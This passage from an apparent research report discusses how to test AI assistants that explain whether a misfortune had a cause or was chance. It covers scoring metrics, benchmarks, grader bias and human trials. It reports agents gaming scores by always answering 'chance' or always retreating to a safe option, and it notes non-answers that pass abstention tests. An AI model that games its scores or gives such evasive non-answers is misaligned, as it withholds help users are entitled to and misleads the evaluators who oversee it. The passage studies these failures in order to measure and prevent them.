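| Faults found | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Replies with no invented cause | 30% | 100% | 87% |
| Correct replies | 30% | 50% | 77% |
| Correct replies if 90% of cases were chance | 6% | 90% | 83% |
| Average of the success rates on faulty and unlucky firms | 30% | 50% | 77% |
| Pairs with both replies correct | 0% | 0% | 59% |

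Counting the faults each assistant finds hardly separates the third assistant from the one that always names a cause, and counting invented causes ranks the one that always says "chance" first. Plain accuracy works only when the two kinds of case are equally common. If 90% of the cases were chance, as they might be in a realistic sample, always saying "chance" would score highest. Averaging the success rate on chance cases with the success rate on faults avoids this, because the result doesn't depend on how common each kind is.

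The last row is the clearest, since an assistant that gives the same kind of reply every time can't get both halves of a pair right. *Dr. No* (2026) reports this measure, called dual accuracy, for questions about images. The third assistant's 59% assumes that its mistakes on the two halves are independent. Dual accuracy needs many cases, though. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on 59% is about 14 points either way, and it could take about a thousand pairs to tell that assistant from one that scores 65%.

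Liu's experiment shows why a tester needs both kinds of case. Liu told three of the agents to report a finding only if it would pass a 5% significance test that allowed for everything they had tried. The table shows the results before and after this instruction, with the average of the two success rates calculated from Liu's figures. The real signals were weak, explaining only 1% of the variation in returns.

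| Agent | False findings | Real signals found | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% | 70% → 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% | 70% → 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% | 65% → 57% |

A test of only chance cases would have shown a great improvement in all three, even though Sol had come to answer "chance" almost every time.

Partial credit for "I can't tell" also has to be set carefully. If that reply always earned 0.8 points, an assistant that gave no other answer would score 80% and beat the third assistant's 77%. The danger is greater if a developer also trains on the score. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained agents to solve a maze for one point or retreat to a safe square for less. With one standard training method, agents soon learned to retreat every time if retreating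 earned 0.3 points or more. The researchers' own method avoided this.

An assistant could satisfy all of these rules by finding faults well and telling every unlucky user "nobody can know". So half of the score for a chance case should depend on whether the reply contains something useful, such as how exposed the firm was and what the user could still check.

### What existing tests would miss

In March 2026, OpenAI released tests for its own rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the rules. Each conversation has a note on what a good reply must do. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the middle of the five scores is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, but it was grading its own replies.

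The method uses fewer than three conversations per point, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view. The conversations are simple everyday ones, with longer and more adversarial ones still to come. The method has no pairs that differ only in the outcome. However, its check on the grader is worth copying. For each conversation, people labelled sample replies as good or bad, and the researchers checked that the grader agreed before they used it.

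*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model wrote most of the 2,360 prompts by imagining situations in which a rule would matter, and other models judged whether each reply followed the rule. In a situation close to this report's subject, a student who had failed an exam asked for encouragement, and GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's rule about realistic optimism by guaranteeing success. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective answer to compare with. A judge that sees only the rule and the conversation can catch a false guarantee, but it can't tell whether a plausible reason for the exam result is true.

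*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know when not to answer. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer, such as how much of a medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Extra training in reasoning made models about 24% worse at declining to answer, and larger models did hardly better than small ones.

For questions about chance, the main weakness of Kirichenko and colleagues' test is that it defines holding back too broadly. It accepts any reply that expresses uncertainty or adds a caveat, so "nobody can know" passes. "It was probably the stress of your divorce, but I can't be certain" might well pass too, so a non-answer, an invented cause and a good reply could all get the same mark. *PhantomBench* (2026), a later test that asks about things that don't exist, comes closer to what is needed because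 it sorts such replies into kinds, such as those that express uncertainty and those that offer an alternative. However, none of its questions come from someone who wants to know why something happened to them.

### Graders that like a good story

Most of these tests use a model as the grader, and the grader may make the same mistakes the test is meant to detect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists known biases of such graders, including a stronger preference for longer answers than people have. One of its examples is the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is right, so a grader that checks only the conclusion will accept the argument, much as people accept a bad decision that paid off. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a grader gave its highest ranking to the adviser with the worst results, because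 that adviser wrote fluently and recommended too much.

Using several graders doesn't guarantee a better result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three models agreed with one another about legal reasoning far more than three people did, but the models' scores had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average score. The people hardly agreed with one another on at least one criterion, so their average may also be a poor standard.

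The question the grader has to answer matters. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked models to explain why a set of rules had led to a refusal. In one case, a family couldn't get public housing because they had too much in savings and also because they owned a suitable home. A model told them only about the savings. That was true, but if they had spent the savings and applied again, they would have been refused again because of the home.

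Three graders then judged thousands of such explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations. On this question, their ratings favoured an explanation that would have helped over one that wouldn't only 56% to 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader favoured the helpful one 97% of the time and the weakest 67%.

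The caterer could be in the same position as the family. If her prices were so low that the firm would have closed anyway, "you lost your biggest client" is true but doesn't help her run her next firm. So the tester should ask the grader what would happen if the caterer acted on the reply. With a simulator, the tester can also test this by making the changes the assistant suggested and running the firm again. Arunkumar did this with the refusals. When three small models had to say exactly what to change, their advice worked only about one time in five.

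A tester can check the grader for outcome bias in much the same way as they check the assistant. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adds an irrelevant detail, such as the supposed author's gender, and tests whether the verdict changes and whether the grader acknowledges the detail's influence. Here the detail would be the outcome, so the grader marks the same assessment of the caterer's decision twice, once with a file in which the firm closed and once with a file in which it did well. If the marks differ, the grader has outcome bias too.

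Current models may be better than people at setting the outcome aside, since those that Jhang tested didn't show the usual hindsight bias when told to do so. Asking a grader for five weighted estimates instead of one doesn't reliably reduce error. In one of Jhang's tests, it reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points but increased that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, by about 10.

Graders should also mark each part of a reply separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows this practice because a good impression on one point tends to raise the marks on others. Without separate marks, a warm, well-written reply to a bereaved father could get credit for accuracy it lacks. Human raters need the same precautions, since people also like one-sided explanations. Having them check each claim against the case file would be better than asking which reply they prefer.

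Suppose a soft grader accepts 40% of the wrong causes in the example with 50 pairs. It would then mark both halves right in about 30% of pairs for the assistant that always names a cause, up from none, and in 67% for the one that tells the cases apart, up from 59%. The gap between the two assistants would shrink from 59 points to 37.

### Measuring what the answers do to people

A reply can pass all of these tests and still leave someone worse off. The simplest test with people measures whether a reply makes their beliefs more accurate. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures whether an explanation of a model's answer helps a reader predict what the model will do next, by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a related test with human users.

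A tester could adapt this to chance by having volunteers run a simulated catering firm until it fails. Each volunteer estimates how many of 100 firms run the same way would fail, reads an assistant's reply, and estimates again. If the true figure is 30 and a volunteer says 80 before reading the reply and 45 after, the reply has cut the error from 50 to 15.

The volunteers would then run a second firm, to show whether the reply improved their decisions. Someone whose prices were fine should keep them, and someone who lost money on every event should raise them. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) shows that such studies are practical. Its 1,648 participants made a series of decisions while talking to a chatbot. More complex conversations tired them more and strengthened some of their biases, so a long, thorough explanation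 might make the next decision worse.

A game can't reproduce the guilt of a widow or a father. To measure that guilt, researchers could use questionnaires such as the Trauma-Related Guilt Inventory, which Edward Kubany and his colleagues published in 1996. It measures feelings of guilt separately from the beliefs behind them, such as a person's belief that they should have known. Researchers should repeat the questionnaire some weeks later, because early guilt often fades by itself. A trial needs about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

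The case of the father whose baby died on the sofa shows that less guilt isn't always a better result. A trial should therefore report guilt, accuracy of belief and later decisions separately. Otherwise, a comforting but false answer could get the best combined score.

Researchers shouldn't give a bereaved parent an invented cause to see how much harm it does. They can compare replies that are all true and that a careful doctor might give, provided nobody knows which is better. For example, half of the participants could get a base rate straight away and the other half only if they asked. Researchers should test invented causes only in the business game, where they can tell the players the truth afterwards.

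Participants also have to know they are in a trial. In 2025 researchers from the University of Zurich caused an outcry when they admitted posting AI-written comments, some in the voice of a trauma counsellor, on a Reddit forum without telling its users. A company that secretly tests two ways of answering grieving users would be doing something similar, even if both answers were honest. Because some bereaved people are at risk of suicide, a trial with them needs more than consent. It also needs clinicians who can step in and a rule, fixed in advance, for stopping if one group gets worse.

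These safeguards may exclude the most distressed people, whom an answer could hurt most. Researchers could start with smaller disappointments, such as a failed driving test or a rejected job application, and move on to illness and bereavement only if the replies do no harm in those cases.
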